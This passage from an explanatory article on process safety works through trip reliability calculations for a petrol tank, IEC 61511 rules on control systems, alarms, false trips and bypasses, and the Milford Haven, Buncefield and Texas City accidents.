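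sensor faults: 0.05 per year × 0.1 = 0.005 per year

other control faults: 0.05 per year × 0.1 × 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.0000045 per year.

The accident now happens about once in 200 years, which is about 560 times as often as with separate sensors. Better valves, better logic or more frequent valve tests would make almost no difference, because the second line is already negligible.

An analyst who overlooked the shared sensor would still multiply the original numbers and conclude that the tank met its target. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that every sensor fault hides the rising petrol, whereas a sensor that failed with a high reading would stop the delivery.

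If only the controller and the alarm share a gauge, as HSE expects at most tanks, the loss of protection is smaller but still significant. Half of the control failures come from the gauge, and the alarm misses these, so only the trip can prevent an accident. The accident becomes 5.5 times as frequent as with separate sensors, and the trip needs a PFD of 0.0018 to meet the target. If the analyst follows HSE's advice for simple analyses and leaves the alarm out of the calculation, the required PFD is 0.001. This is stricter than necessary for this tank, so the simple rule errs on the side of safety.

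### How much to trust an ordinary control system

The control system appears twice in the LOPA for the tank. It causes the accident when it fails, and it can also help to prevent one, because the alarm usually reaches the operator through its screens. If the control system was not built to IEC 61511, the standard limits how reliable a company may assume it is in either role.

When a BPCS failure is the initiating cause of a hazard, the assumed dangerous failure rate may not be lower than one in 100,000 hours, or 0.088 failures a year, which is close to the 0.1 in the example. Under the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, the BPCS could be credited with a risk reduction factor of less than 10 as a protection layer. The 2016 edition also allows a factor of exactly 10. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016) describes this change as catching up with the common practice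 of using a PFD of 0.1.

Both limits are set where SIL 1 begins, so an ordinary control system cannot claim, on either measure, the reliability that a SIL 1 function has to demonstrate. A company that wants to claim more has to design the BPCS to the standard, which includes formal control of changes. A well-kept control system may reduce risk by more than a factor of 10, but its owner has not had to prove it, and engineers change the system often.

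On the Kenexis podcast, Ed Marszal says a company can claim even a factor of 10 only if it documents the protective function, tests it at suitable intervals, protects it against tampering and controls changes to it. He describes the industry's record on documentation as "hit or miss". In January 2025, an American committee he sits on was discussing a standard for documenting and testing such functions.

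Without a further limit, an analyst could list several functions in the same controller and multiply their credits. The BPCS on the tank might sound an alarm at 19 m, close a second valve at 19.2 m and stop the supply pump at 19.3 m. If each function counted for a factor of 10, the one controller would appear to reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. Under the 2016 limits on counting the BPCS, as with the fired heater, the company could count only one of the three functions when a BPCS fault is the cause, and no more than two for any other cause.

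Marszal bases the limit of two on fault trees. He finds that two layers sharing only the controller's processor can still achieve a combined factor of 100, but that the shared processor keeps a set of layers from reaching 1,000. Suppose the processor has a PFD of 0.001 and each layer has a PFD of 0.1. Two independent layers would both fail with probability 0.01, and sharing the processor raises this only to about 0.011. Three independent layers would all fail with probability 0.001, and sharing the processor doubles this to about 0.002, so the processor accounts for more of the result as the analyst counts more layers.

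### Why the standard avoids SIL 4

IEC 61511 discourages companies from relying on an extremely reliable trip to deal with a very dangerous process, though the same arithmetic might suggest doing so. The Bureau of Indian Standards text says that companies should avoid SIL 4 where reasonably practicable, because that reliability is hard to achieve and maintain through the life of the plant. If an analysis calls for SIL 4, the company has to consider changing the process or adding other layers of protection.

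A company that still wants a SIL 4 function must either demonstrate explicitly, through analysis and testing, that the function meets the target, or have both long operating experience with the components and enough failure data on them. It may not claim that any function is better than SIL 4. According to Derbyshire, the second edition adds guidance on how to avoid such high requirements and does not cover SIL 4 application programs. A technical report from IEC (2020) explains that the edition also adds requirements for any company claiming a total risk reduction above 10,000 from all of its instrumented safeguards. Without these requirements, a company could avoid the rules for SIL 4 by combining several lower-rated functions.

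The tank example shows how hard SIL 4 would be to achieve. Faults in its two valves alone contribute 0.0007 to the PFD, seven times what SIL 4 allows for the entire function. SIL 4 would also be hard to confirm from experience. The trip is needed about once a century, when the controls fail and the operator misses the failure. At a PFD of 0.0001, it would fail when needed about once in a million years. Even a company with 1,000 such tanks would wait about 1,000 years for the first failure, so its records could not distinguish SIL 4 from SIL 3.

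In its 2025 draft, IEC keeps 0.00001 as the lowest PFD that anyone may claim for a single safety system. It says this is the best that relatively complex systems, such as programmable ones, can currently achieve, and that simpler systems might do better. Instead of relying on a single SIL 4 function, a plant can combine several less demanding ones. In an example from the 2003 text, a SIL 2 system and a SIL 1 system together meet a SIL 3 requirement. This works only if the two systems are independent, for the same reason that a second valve did not make the tank's trip 100 times better.

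### Rarer accidents of the same size

A trip limits how bad an accident can be only when it works. With a PFD of 0.009, the tank's trip fails in nine demands out of 1,000, and the spill is then as large as it would be without one. At the filling rate in HSE's worked example, 20 cubic metres of petrol a minute would pour over the rim until someone noticed.

The size of that spill depends on how much petrol is left in the delivery. The harm it causes depends on where the vapour can drift, what can ignite it, and how far away people work and live. People determine these factors when they design the site and plan deliveries.

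Some safety functions act after a release has begun and can make it smaller. Suppose a petrol detector inside the containment wall closes the inlet valve five minutes after the overflow starts, limiting the spill to 100 cubic metres. If this function has a PFD of 0.1, one spill in ten still grows to its full size. A safety function therefore changes how likely accidents of different sizes are, but not how large the worst possible accident is.

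For many industrial hazards, a company can reasonably treat an accident expected once in 100,000 years as negligible, and this is the reason for setting a target. This reasoning is weaker where a single accident would be intolerable or where the estimate could be badly wrong. If the analyst has overlooked a shared sensor, the accident is hundreds of times more likely than calculated. But a depot that has only 300 cubic metres left to receive cannot spill more than that from the delivery, whatever mistakes the analyst made.

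Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, argued from the 1970s for reducing hazards at their source, an approach now called inherently safer design. A plant can hold less of a dangerous material, use it at lower temperature and pressure, or replace it with a safer one. For example, a chemical works might make a toxic intermediate as needed instead of storing a tank of it.

Inherently safer design has drawbacks. A petrol depot cannot replace petrol with a safer substance, because it exists to store petrol. If it halves the size of each delivery and takes twice as many, the largest spill from a delivery is half as big, but operators have twice as many chances to overfill the tank. Smaller stocks may also move some of the hazard onto the roads by requiring more tankers. Most plants therefore limit their stocks of hazardous material as far as their business allows and rely on trips to make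 the remaining accidents rare.

### Mistakes that the formulas leave out

The formula λT/2 covers equipment that worked and then broke, but not systematic failures, which are present from the start. If the specification puts the tank's trip point above the rim, the trip's true PFD is 1, but the formula still gives 0.009. The trip would also pass a proof test that checks whether the logic trips at its specified level.

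If there is a 2% chance that a trip contains a mistake of this kind, the overall PFD is about 0.029, nearly three times the tank's target. Neither monthly testing nor a second valve would help. No one can reliably tell whether the right figure is 2%, 0.2% or 10%. Critics can fairly object that the formulas give precise figures for worn valves but none for an engineer's misunderstanding, which could be the greater danger.

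The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that people can assess many systematic causes of failure only qualitatively. IEC's 2025 draft says that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, and that there is "no known way to prove the absence of faults" in reasonably complex safety software. The draft still allows a company that has met all the standard's requirements to claim the target probability of failure on demand.

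Those requirements concern how people build and maintain the system. The company needs proper safety management, competent staff and an independent functional safety assessment. It must also use specified techniques to avoid and control mistakes, and these become stricter at higher SILs. A SIL 3 function therefore has to meet a calculated limit on hardware failures and also be built and maintained more rigorously.

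According to IEC (2026), Part 2 of the planned third edition of IEC 61508 will distinguish more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that its equipment has achieved. It will also add requirements on common cause failures. Voting on Part 2 closes in November 2026.

Competent staff, careful reviews and outside assessors plausibly catch mistakes, including a trip point set above the tank's rim. But it is a convention that a trip is assumed to fail less than once in 1,000 demands if the company followed the SIL 3 procedures. That convention rests on the engineering judgement of the people who wrote the standard, whereas the valve's failure rate can come from counting failed valves.

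The 2003 text gives a more modest reason for defining SILs with numbers, which is that they provide an objective target for comparing designs. The formulas are well suited to that. They can show that a second valve would protect the tank more than a better logic unit would. A wrong trip point would defeat both designs equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The formulas are much less reliable for predicting how often the tank will overflow.

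## Operators, overrides and the cost of a false trip

The tank's trip acts without anyone's attention or agreement. Its logic closes the valve even if the operator is asleep, busy with another tank or certain that the level is fine. The trip is independent of people only when it acts. People chose the trip point, they test the trip and can take it out of service, and they decide when petrol may flow again afterwards.

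Clauses 11.2.7 and 11.2.8 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text require the reset and the emergency stop button, unless the written specification for the SIS makes an exception to either rule. Under these rules, an operator can cause a shutdown at any time while the trip is in service, and only a deliberate reset can end it.

On the tank, the button closes the same valve as the trip, so it is useless if that valve, the trip's least reliable part, has seized. The button can make up for faults in the sensor and the logic, but only if someone notices the petrol rising.

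Operators therefore have to understand the trip even though it works without them. The standard requires companies to teach them the trip points, the action the trip takes and the hazard it protects against. They also have to know when they may use each bypass switch, when to use the manual shutdown, and what to do if an alarm indicates a fault in the SIS.

### When an operator's response counts as a protection layer

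An alarm can prevent harm only if someone acts on it. According to exida's *Managing Alarms to Support Operational Discipline*, the industry's alarm standards define an alarm as a signal of a malfunction or abnormal condition that needs a timely response from the operator. A message that a pump has started does not meet this definition, even if it comes with a loud sound.

An alarm does not count as a protection layer if the fault that starts the accident also silences it, as with the tank's stuck gauge. The operator also needs a definite action to take and enough time to take it, and time is easy to overlook. AIChE's *People Are a Critical Part of Safe Operations* (2023) describes a company reviewing its tanks of flammable liquid, where an engineer admitted that the last alarm was set at 99% of the tank's height. On the 20 m petrol tank, that would be 20 cm below the rim. Petrol rising at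 1 m an hour would reach the rim 12 minutes after the alarm. At the 2.4 m an hour in HSE's worked example, it would take five minutes. HSE allows five minutes for the human response alone, so the valve would have no time to close.

Even a well-placed alarm counts for little in a risk calculation. If it runs through the basic process control system (BPCS), its risk reduction factor cannot exceed 10, the limit for an ordinary control system. An alarm with its own sensor and wiring is not subject to that limit, but it still depends on an operator. *Plug the Holes in the Swiss Cheese Model* (Stauffer, Sands and Strobhar, 2017) describes a model in which the operator can miss the alarm, misidentify the cause or take the wrong action.

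Suppose the alarm equipment has a PFD of 0.01 and the operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten. The PFD of the whole layer is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 0.11.

Perfect equipment would reduce the probability of failure only to 0.1. A second alarm in the same room would not lower it to 0.01, because an operator who is away from the desk or has misread the situation will probably fail to respond correctly to either one.

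IEC 61511 allows people to be part of a safety function, but it applies the rules for safety functions to them. When a company calculates how likely the function is to fail, it must include the failure rate of any human response. The standard also covers alarms that sound when the SIS detects a dangerous fault in its own equipment. If an operator is supposed to respond by closing a valve, the alarm is part of the SIS and must be independent of the BPCS. If the operator only has to call a technician, the alarm can stay in the BPCS, but the company must still test it and control changes to it.

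### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. A thunderstorm had upset the plant that morning, and operators spent hours trying to steady it. Meanwhile, liquid hydrocarbon was flowing into a vessel and could not get out. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* records that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The liquid eventually reached the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. A pipe there broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and ignited.

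According to HSE's full investigation report, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they had shared the alarms equally, each would have had about five seconds to read an alarm, work out what it meant and act. HSE allows five minutes for responding to a single high-level alarm on a petrol tank.

These numbers undermine the usual way of counting alarms. A PFD of 0.1 is plausible when a single alarm sounds and the plant is otherwise quiet. But the disturbance that triggers an important alarm can also trigger hundreds of others, so the operator is most likely to fail when the response matters most. An analyst who multiplies the frequency of the disturbance by 0.1 assumes that the disturbance doesn't affect the operator's chance of failing.

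HSE also found that the control room's displays gave no overview of the process, and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. A working high-level trip on the vessel would have avoided both problems, because it would not have depended on operators picking out one alarm from 275 or deciding to stop production.

Trips still depend on what people do. Foord argues in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction* that an entirely new failure of technology rarely causes an accident, and that the issue is almost always what people have or have not done. The most direct way for people to defeat a trip is to switch it off, and false trips give them a reason to do so.

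### How often a trip acts for nothing

A false trip, or spurious trip, shuts down a process that was not in danger. Designers accept that de-energising to trip causes some false trips, but the number depends heavily on how they arrange the equipment.

Suppose each level sensor on the tank develops a fault that falsely signals a high level once in 100,000 hours, and that technicians repair it within 24 hours. With one sensor, every such fault causes a false trip:

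0.00001 × 8,760 ≈ 0.088 per year, or about one in 11 years.

With two sensors, either of which can trip the valve, there are twice as many opportunities:

2 × 0.00001 × 8,760 ≈ 0.18 per year.

With three sensors voting two out of three, a single false reading does nothing. A false trip needs a fault in any one of the three, followed by a fault in either of the other two during the 24-hour repair:

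3 × 0.00001 × 2 × 0.00001 × 24 × 8,760 ≈ 0.00013 per year,

or about one in 8,000 years. No real depot should expect that, because the sensors also have common causes of failure. If these account for 10% of the faults, the comparison changes:

| Arrangement of sensors | False trips a year, independent faults only | False trips a year, 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.088 | 0.088 |
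| One out of two | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Two out of three | 0.00013 | 0.0089 |

Nearly all the false trips that remain with two-out-of-three voting come from a single cause that affects more than one sensor. Voting still cuts the false trip rate by a factor of ten compared with one sensor, which makes the two extra instruments worthwhile.

The result also depends on the 24-hour repair. If nobody noticed the first false reading until the yearly test, the two remaining sensors would each have months to fail. The rate of false trips from independent faults would rise to about 0.023 a year, nearly 200 times as high. Extra sensors also don't prevent false trips that start elsewhere. The depot's second shut-off valve made the trip more reliable, but either valve can now close by mistake and stop the delivery.

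One false trip in 11 years may be tolerable on a single tank, but a refinery with 200 such trip systems, each with one sensor, would have about 18 false trips a year, or one every three weeks. Some would stop a whole unit, and restarting a unit exposes it to conditions that don't occur in steady running. A false trip therefore reduces safety somewhat, as well as costing money.

False trips also affect how much staff trust the system. In the risk calculation for the tank, the trip is needed once a century, or 0.01 times a year. A single sensor causes 0.088 false trips a year, so about nine trips in ten are false, and an operator who assumes the latest one is false will usually be right. With two-out-of-three voting, about half of trips are false.

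### Bypassing a trip, and putting it back

Some bypasses are necessary. A technician has to disconnect a sensor to calibrate it without stopping the plant. A fired heater with a low-flow trip could never start if the trip were active before liquid was flowing, so designers provide a start-up override. AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2021) lists several names for the practice, including impairing, suppression and jumpering, which is bridging an electrical circuit with a wire.

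Staff bypass other trips because false trips keep interrupting their work. For example, the tank's sensor might stop two deliveries in a month, each time with the level well below the limit. The staff know that the sensor is faulty, a ship is waiting, and the spare part will arrive on Thursday. Bypassing the trip until then solves their immediate problem. Over ten years, a manager at this depot has a 58% chance of at least one false trip. Even if the trip is bypassed for all ten years, the chance of the fire it is meant to prevent is about 1%. Most managers who bypass a trip will therefore never have a reason to regret it, so their experience is a poor guide to the risk.

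IEC 61511 deals with this partly by restricting bypasses. The design must minimise the need to bypass the SIS while the plant is running. Key locks or passwords must protect the bypass switches, and an alarm or operating procedure must alert the operator when any part of the SIS is bypassed. Under the standard, a bypass should also leave alarms and the manual shutdown working. A technician can defeat a trip without a bypass switch by "forcing" an input, which makes the logic use a fixed value instead of the sensor's reading. The standard prohibits forcing while the SIS is in service unless procedures and access controls cover it, and requires an announcement or alarm when it is done.

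Before a new plant starts up, someone must return every bypass to normal and remove every forced value. The company must also have written procedures stating what extra precautions apply during any later bypass. AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* advises against combining a bypass with a non-routine change to the process. It also recommends checking, before the bypass begins, that any instrument used in place of the trip works.

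The strictest requirement applies when a trip has a known dangerous fault and no spare channel. The company may keep running during the repair only if other measures reduce the risk by at least as much as the healthy trip did. The petrol tank's trip reduces the risk by a factor of about 100. An operator assigned to watch the level might reduce it by a factor of 10, which would not be enough alone. The depot could instead accept only deliveries smaller than the empty space in the tank, or it could stop filling. If the repair takes longer than the risk calculation assumed, the standard requires the company to take a specified action to reach or keep a safe state, which may mean shutting down.

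Even one day of bypass a year puts the tank's trip over its PFD limit. If someone forgets to remove a bypass for 30 days while deliveries continue, the average PFD for the year rises from 0.009 to about 0.09. The trip is then about ten times as likely to fail when needed, and no improvement to the sensors or valves could make up for that. The rules on passwords and alarms make a forgotten bypass less likely, but a manager with the password can still decide that a delivery matters more and bypass the trip.

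The standard is also meant to remove the temptation to defeat trips. The specification for an SIS must state the highest acceptable rate of false trips, so designers have to consider it alongside the trip point and the response time. Once the plant is running, the company must investigate each false trip and change the system if necessary. This seems at least as important as the locks, because staff have little reason to defeat a trip that almost never stops the plant without cause.

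### Why companies accepted the cost

A trip can save money on average. Suppose an overfill fire costs a company £300 million and a false trip costs £20,000. Without the trip, a fire happens once in 1,000 years, so the average loss is £300,000 a year. With the trip, the average loss from fires falls to £2,700 a year, and false trips from the single sensor add about £1,800. The trip therefore saves money if the equipment and its tests cost less than about £295,500 a year.

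A company may not buy the trip, even though these invented figures show why it should want one. A depot without a trip has a 99% chance of going ten years without a fire, and during that time it looks cheaper and runs with fewer interruptions than a competitor that has one. The company also may not pay for all the damage a fire does to its neighbours.

Insurance could correct part of this. An insurer that covers 1,000 unprotected depots would expect to pay for about one such fire a year, so it sees losses that a single depot probably never will. Insurance firms do look at how plants manage their trips. *Managing the Defeat of Safety Instrumented System Trips and Alarms*, by the insurance broker Marsh, describes what an oil, gas or petrochemical company must do for Marsh to rate its bypass system "very good". Marsh says that defeating a trip for even a single shift could be unacceptable in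 some cases, and that the plant might then have to shut down for the repair. This is a demanding standard for a commercial firm to set for its own clients, but the paper doesn't report how many of them meet it or how much a poor rating adds to a premium.

Law and published standards developed over the same period:

| Year | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | First Seveso directive, named after an Italian town contaminated by a chemical release in 1976 | European law |
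| 1992 | Process safety management rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | US law |
| 1996 | ISA 84, on safety instrumented systems | US industry standard |
| 1996 | Second Seveso directive, replaced by a third in 2012 | European law |
| 1998 | First parts of IEC 61508 | International standard |
| 2003 | IEC 61511 | International standard |
| 2010 | IEC 61508, second edition | International standard |
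| 2016 | IEC 61511, second edition | International standard |

The laws impose general duties and don't require specific equipment, such as a SIL 2 trip on a particular vessel. The Seveso directives require companies that hold large quantities of dangerous substances to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their effects. The OSHA rule requires companies to analyse their hazards and inspect and test their emergency shutdown systems.

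The standards supply that detail, but they are not laws. National requirements take precedence over IEC 61511 where they exist. In the United States, the OSHA rule requires a company to document that its equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". In 2000 OSHA told the society that publishes ISA 84 that it regarded the standard as an example of such practice. A company could still use another method, but it would have to justify it to an inspector.

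British law similarly requires employers to weigh the cost of a safeguard against the losses it would avoid, and it favours safety. Employers must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so they can refuse a safeguard only when its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers need guidance on this as well as on equipment, and EEMUA's *Application of IEC 61511 to safety instrumented systems in the process industries* (2025), written by an association of companies that own industrial plant, covers civil liability, existing installations and cost-benefit analysis.

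The rules are less strict for older plants. The OSHA rule lets a company keep equipment built to codes that are no longer in general use, provided it determines and documents that the equipment is designed, maintained, tested and operated safely. When the United States adopted IEC 61511 as a national standard in 2004, it added a similar clause for existing safety systems. The current American version dates from 2018, according to Emerson's *Alarm Management Meets SIS*. Rebuilding every old trip at once would have been very expensive and required many shutdowns and restarts. But the exemption lets companies judge whether their own oldest systems are safe, and those companies would have to pay for any replacements.

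Petrol tanks got an even broader exemption. The OSHA rule excludes flammable liquids stored in tanks at atmospheric pressure, as long as they stay below their boiling point without refrigeration. OSHA said that it did not believe these liquids had the same potential for catastrophe as the others it was regulating, and that an older rule already covered them.

That left overfill protection at American fuel depots largely to industry standards. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Consider robust tank overfill prevention*, which a tank gauge manufacturer distributes, says the American Petroleum Institute's 1996 standard on overfilling was a response to an unacceptable rate of overfills. The standard's requirements were broad enough to include sites that had no instruments and relied on the operator.

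In October 2009 petrol overflowed from a tank at the Caribbean Petroleum terminal in Puerto Rico and the vapour exploded. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) report, *Caribbean Petroleum Tank Terminal Explosion and Multiple Tank Fires* (2015), lists the absence of redundant or independent safeguards against overfilling among the gaps in regulation. The owner had the same commercial reasons as any other company to avoid a fire, but these were not enough to prevent one. In Britain, by contrast, most of the risk studies that HSE examined after the Buncefield explosion favoured a high-integrity system.

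Evidence from two accidents in two countries is too limited to establish how much each motive contributed. Good public figures on how many older plants upgraded their trips, and at what cost, are hard to find. Industry also had its own reasons to write standards. The introduction to IEC 61511 claims that consistent practice has economic as well as safety benefits, and a company can use a risk calculation to identify where a cheaper trip is good enough. Still, the tank cases suggest that expected losses alone were not enough reason for every company to install an independent safeguard. An accident followed by pressure from a regulator appears to have been more effective, at least where the hazard had previously seemed modest.

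### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is close to its first revision since 2010. In June 2026, IEC registered the final text of Part 3, on software, for formal approval. Part 1 completed an earlier round of voting in May 2025 (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2025).

Voting on the final texts of Parts 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). In mid-November IEC still listed them as in development, with no result announced. The 61508 Association expects the new edition to be available in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The 2010 edition therefore remains the published one in December 2026.

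Part 1 will include more detailed requirements for competence and new requirements for the independence of people who check functional safety. Its scope will also clarify how the standard treats human factors, security and artificial intelligence, though IEC says the related requirements apply only to hazard and risk analysis. Part 3 will add requirements for the tools engineers use to develop safety software and for retesting software after a change.

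The rules on bypasses, resets and alarms in Part 1 of IEC 61511 will continue to apply to refineries and fuel depots until IEC revises that standard too. IEC (2026) still sells the 2016 edition of Part 1, with an amendment from 2017.

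## What accidents and test records show

In two accidents in 2005, operators overfilled a vessel because a faulty instrument showed the wrong level, and the escaping vapour exploded. The Buncefield fuel depot in England had a separate automatic trip that failed to act, while the vessel at BP's Texas City refinery in the United States had no automatic trip. Both accidents happened after IEC 61511 and its American counterpart, ISA 84, were published.

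### Buncefield, 11 December 2005

The Competent Authority, which is HSE and the Environment Agency acting together, gives the official account of the causes in *Buncefield* (2011). It could not publish the full account until the criminal trials had ended. The site belonged to Hertfordshire Oil Storage, a joint venture of Total and Chevron that Total ran day to day.

At 18:50 on 10 December, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. The tank's gauge stuck at 03:05 the next morning. The control room screen kept showing the same level while the tank filled, and three alarms that relied on the gauge did not sound. An independent high-level switch, set above the alarm levels, should have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines, but it did neither. Petrol began spilling from the roof vents at 05:37.

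More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour spread into a cloud about 360 m across. Tanker drivers and people outside the depot noticed it and told the staff. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump, and the cloud exploded almost immediately. A spark from the pump probably ignited it. The fire burned for five days. The accident injured more than 40 people but killed no one. It happened early on a Sunday, when the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet.

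The gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, when the tank came back into service after maintenance. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called in Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that maintained it. Nobody established why it kept sticking. The 14 failures did not appear in the site's defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

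The gauge at Buncefield stuck 14 times in 102 days, or about 50 times a year. The risk calculation for the example tank used a rate of one dangerous control system failure every ten years. Most of the gauge failures did not threaten an overfill, because the tank had room or someone noticed. But if even one in 50 would have led to an overfill, the controls were failing dangerously about once a year, ten times as often as in the example.

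### A test lever without a padlock

The high-level switch failed for a different reason. In normal use, the tank's floating lid would rise and lift a weight that hung from the switch, which would trigger the shutdown. TAV Engineering had designed the switch so that technicians could also test it without filling the tank, by raising a lever to simulate a high level. After the test, they had to return the lever to the horizontal position, where a padlock held it.

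The same model could also detect low levels, and technicians tested that function by lowering the lever. On a tank that needed protection against high levels, lowering the lever disabled the switch. Motherwell ordered the switch and fitted it in July 2004 without the padlock, apparently because its staff thought the padlock only prevented tampering. TAV had not told them otherwise. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in the disabled position after a test or fall into it.

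The tank's original switch, from the early 1980s, could not be checked, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). The new switch could be checked, but the test itself could leave the trip disabled. The usual formula for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a trip works when a proof test ends and may break later. At Buncefield, more frequent tests would have given technicians more chances to leave the trip disabled. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal.

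The gauge and the switch were physically separate, and neither fault caused the other, but the same people were responsible for both. Motherwell maintained the gauge and installed the switch, and Total's managers did not adequately supervise either job. No manager considered the two problems together, even though, as the Competent Authority points out, the unreliable gauge made the depot depend more on the switch, and the often inoperable switch made it depend more on the gauge.

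The depot had run tanks without a working trip before. By the first week of April 2004, staff knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was broken, but they kept using the tank until the replacement arrived on 1 July. A busy neighbouring tank had operated for at least nine months with no high-level switch. One supervisor had asked for a back-up switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable.

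### Other safeguards at the depot

Supervisors had come to use the alarms to control filling. When storage was short, they sometimes let the level pass the "high" alarm, and occasionally the "high-high" alarm too. This used up part of the margin below the rim before anything had gone wrong.

They also lacked information about the pipeline and did not know that its flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. An increase of that size cuts the time needed to fill a given space by almost 40%. The depot had no automatic check on whether the operators still had enough time to respond.

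The control room screen showed a red emergency stop button meant to close the tank valves. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. They could have stopped the pipeline filling Tank 912 only by telephoning another terminal or using a manual call point on a neighbouring company's site.

The gauge's software might have revealed the fault. The JRC account describes a function that compared the level's intended and actual movement and could raise an alarm if they differed. It was apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912 that night. The Competent Authority mentions a similar alarm, but only in later versions of the system, so the two accounts may refer to different features.

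The bunds around the tanks also failed. They have to hold liquid during a fire, but the fire destroyed the sealant in joints that had no metal or plastic strip to keep liquid in. Fuel and firefighting foam leaked out and reached the groundwater. Staff had seen leaks in one bund before the accident, but no one had repaired them.

Five companies were convicted. The court fined Total £2.6 million, Hertfordshire Oil Storage £1.45 million, the operator of a neighbouring site £300,000, and Motherwell and TAV £1,000 each. Fines and costs together came to £8.4 million, although HSE's *Buncefield response* gives a total of almost £10 million. The judge said that the failings had more to do with slackness and complacency than with cost-cutting.

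The official inquiry also called for high-integrity systems to prevent overfilling at depots. The Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* gave first priority to keeping fuel inside the tank. The depot already had a separate trip, so the lesson was partly about how companies specify, test and maintain such systems.

### Texas City, 23 March 2005

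The Texas City explosion killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion. The accident began in a 52 m distillation tower that separated lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. The tower normally held a few metres of liquid at the bottom. During a start-up after maintenance, operators pumped liquid in for more than three hours without letting any out. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) published its final report on the accident in March 2007.

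The level transmitter covered only a 1.5 m span near the bottom of the tower. A full reading corresponded to about 2.7 m, so it could not have shown how far the tower had overfilled. It also gave a falling reading while the level rose:

| Time | Actual level | Transmitter reading |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 20 m | 93% |
| 11:50 | 30 m | 88% |
| 12:42 | 43 m | 80% |
| 13:04 | 48 m | 78% |

The transmitter measured the level by weighing an object that hung in the liquid. As the liquid rises around the object, it supports more of the object's weight, and the transmitter converts that change into a level reading. Once the object is fully submerged, a further rise has no effect, and the reading depends only on the liquid's density. The operators were heating the liquid, which made it less dense, so it supported less of the weight and the reading fell.

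Technicians should have calibrated the transmitter for the liquid at its working temperature, but the instrument's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process. The transmitter still worked, but its readings were correct only for the earlier liquid. CSB calculated that, at the temperature reached on the day, a completely submerged transmitter would read 78%, the same reading it gave at 13:04.

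At 13:14 liquid flowed over the top of the tower and down a pipe to three relief valves. The valves opened for six minutes and sent the liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel for collecting releases, with a tall stack open to the air. The drum and stack together could hold about 86,000 litres, while the tower could hold 586,000. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All those killed were contractors in or near temporary office trailers, the closest of them 37 m from the drum.

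The relief valves worked as designed and reduced the pressure in the tower, but the next layer of protection had too little capacity for the liquid they released. A relief valve can keep a vessel from bursting and still cause a disaster if the release has nowhere safe to go.

### The broken alarm and the missing trip

The tower had a second high-level alarm with its own switch, which did not depend on the transmitter, but it never sounded. The CSB found that worn and misaligned parts had jammed the alarm's mechanism. Staff had reported the alarm as faulty several times in the previous two years. Maintenance records showed the jobs as closed, but the workers said they had never completed the repairs.

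A sight glass on the side of the tower was there for checking the level by eye and calibrating the transmitter, but it had been too dirty to see through for years. The shut-off valves that isolated these instruments from the process leaked, so technicians could not remove the transmitter for repair while the unit was running and probably could not clean the glass. Leaking valves also delayed the repair of the second alarm. The separate instruments therefore had a common cause of failure in their maintenance, even though no electrical fault linked them.

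BP replaced the leaking valves on the transmitter and sight glass during the shutdown, but put off repairing the transmitter until after the start-up. On 22 March, technicians began checking the unit's critical alarms. A supervisor told them to stop because there was no time, then initialled the form to say that the checks were complete.

The tower had no automatic shutdown for high liquid levels. CSB says preventing an overfill depended on operators acting correctly and in time. They had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and the screen that showed liquid leaving the unit did not show liquid entering it. For towers where an overfill could have severe consequences, CSB recommends duplicate instruments and a highly reliable safety instrumented system (SIS).

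Even a trip connected to the badly calibrated transmitter might have prevented the accident. The first high-level alarm, set at 72%, sounded at 03:09, when the liquid was still cold and the reading was roughly right. The night operator kept filling until the reading reached 99%. A trip set at 72% would have stopped the feed ten hours before the explosion. This suggests that the lack of an automatic shutoff mattered more than the error in the reading, although sharing the transmitter would have been poor design.

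Staff would have had a strong reason to bypass such a trip unless BP had also changed the start-up method, because operators regularly filled the tower above this level when starting up. In 15 of the previous 19 start-ups, the liquid rose above the transmitter's range, and in eight of these it stayed there for more than an hour. With about three demands a year, a trip with a PFD of 0.01 would fail about once in 33 years. The same trip would fail about once in 10,000 years on the example petrol tank, which needs its trip once a century.

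### What the refinery already knew

Another tower in the same unit had overfilled in February 1994, also with a misleading level reading. Between 1994 and 2004 the blowdown drum was involved in eight serious incidents, six of which produced a vapour cloud at or near ground level. The refinery investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. If one of the vapour clouds had ignited, the disaster could have happened up to 11 years earlier.

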